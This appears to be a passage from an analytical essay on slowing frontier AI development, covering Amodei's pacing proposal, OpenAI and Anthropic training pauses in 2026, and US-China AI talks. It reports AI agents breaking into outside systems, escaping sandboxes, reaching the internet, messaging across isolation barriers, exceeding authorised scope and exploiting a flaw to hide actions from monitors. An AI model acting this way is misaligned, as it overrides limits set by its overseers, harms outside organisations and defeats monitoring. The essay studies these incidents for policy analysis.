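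In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down enough to gain "an extra year or two". He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. This was consistent with his view in January that it is futile for one company to stop alone, because he was now asking all of them to slow down together.

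Two extra years would be very valuable under most of the timing models' assumptions. If safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year, two years of it would lower a 50% risk to 32%. On the person-affecting view, up to 124 million people, about 1.5% of humanity, might die who could otherwise have been saved. That would be a terrible loss, but it is less than a tenth of the expected loss that the safety work would prevent.

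The response came close to what Grace had hoped for. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Three of the most important leaders in AI had thus publicly endorsed slowing down, but they promised much less. Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match that. Evaluators inside a company can find dangers and tell outsiders about them, which would make a slowdown easier to verify, but their presence doesn't by itself delay anything. Neither Amodei's essay nor the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" binds anyone to a slower schedule. Grace's guess therefore needs a qualification. Leaders may need to be convinced that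 the danger is real, but each also has to believe that the others will slow down.

### What the companies actually stopped

Both companies had already halted some of their work that summer. Every halt followed an incident or a failed test:

| Company | What went wrong | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test | Trial-and-error training of models meant for release, and its largest planned run of this kind | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August |
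| Anthropic, August | Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests | The planned public release of that model | Shelved |

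Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during its August pause. The company still released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September, six days after the large training run restarted. It may have given up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had planned to sell that model. But the series continued, and Hong (2026) included GPT-6.2 Astra in tests of AI systems on real work.

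The September pause is the clearest case because OpenAI later explained what it did with the time. The incident that triggered it probably happened on 20 September. OpenAI had earlier reported an incident on that date, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days, which fits with training resuming on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably an error.

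OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. They escaped from sandboxes (closed-off computers), moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to send messages across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI repaired the faults, tightened its monitoring and barred internet access for frontier training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

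One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an attacker could exploit it to run code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The pause therefore also made people outside OpenAI safer. It modestly supports the idea that a late pause is especially productive, since researchers used very capable agents to find these escape routes. But the agents found ways to harm outsiders in the process, so this kind of safety work needs strong containment before it starts.

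Eleven days is very little time by the standards of the timing models. If safety work removes 20% of the risk each year, 11 days remove about 0.7% of it, enough to lower a 50% risk to 49.7%. The pause was more useful than this calculation implies, because OpenAI was repairing particular faults rather than waiting for general progress in alignment, and a repair that takes a week can prevent harm for years. However, OpenAI mainly repaired the containment around its models and did much less to address why the models tried to get past it.

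OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart. It had said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and on 23 October it announced that it had resumed on 1 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the company had met its own condition for restarting.

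These pauses are good evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI stopped its most valuable work twice in two months without a law, a treaty or a rival's promise to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused something voluntarily within six months of Transformer's report on Anthropic's new policy, which was headlined "The end of voluntary pauses". But they stopped after embarrassing and possibly expensive failures, when any company would have had reason to check its systems. Nobody paused because of a frightening forecast of superintelligence, and a superintelligence that hid its intentions might not cause an incident that warned people in time.

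The pauses are also weak evidence that a company would accept falling behind. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Companies prepare such launches for months, so the timing doesn't prove that either would have refused to join a longer pause. But the industry kept releasing stronger models while one of its leaders paused. A company can probably accept losing eleven days to its competitors, but giving up a year would be much harder.

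### Washington and Beijing

Governments could make a joint slowdown easier by assuring each company that the others will obey the same rule. The Trump administration doesn't want to. In September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and vowed never to "stifle" the technology. At the end of the month, he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors that has no legal force. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three weeks earlier, so at least one leading company had asked for more regulation than the government would impose.

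Talks with China have gone further than this would suggest, though not on the pace of AI development. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue about AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

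The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained the aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to guard against misunderstandings. Inspectors checking that a rival's model was safe, or that a training run had stopped, would need some of the same knowledge. The incident channel could also help, because a government told promptly about an escaped system is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

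AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement would reduce the danger that a machine starts a war, but it does not limit how capable AI may become, and neither government has explained how the other could check its compliance.

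BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Other accounts don't mention this, so it deserves little weight for now. The Chinese account described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* includes only a promise of greater cooperation on AI. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

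Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. American companies usually predict the opposite, arguing that China would never slow down. But his statements are not binding, and China has an obvious interest in a slowdown while it is short of advanced chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state-affiliated newspaper Global Times, reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the meeting. China objected to the restrictions.

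Amodei's January essay treats chip controls as a way to gain time for caution, and they could do that if the United States used its lead to go more slowly. The administration has kept the controls but rejected the slowdown. To Beijing this must look like an attempt to win the race, which gives China more reason to hurry and less reason to believe an American offer to stop.

The two leaders are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could try Bostrom's limited agreement on a very small scale by idling the largest training centres in both countries for two weeks while each side's inspectors visited the other's centres. The companies could bear the cost, since the pause would be only three days longer than OpenAI's in September, and each government would learn whether the other was willing to allow inspections.
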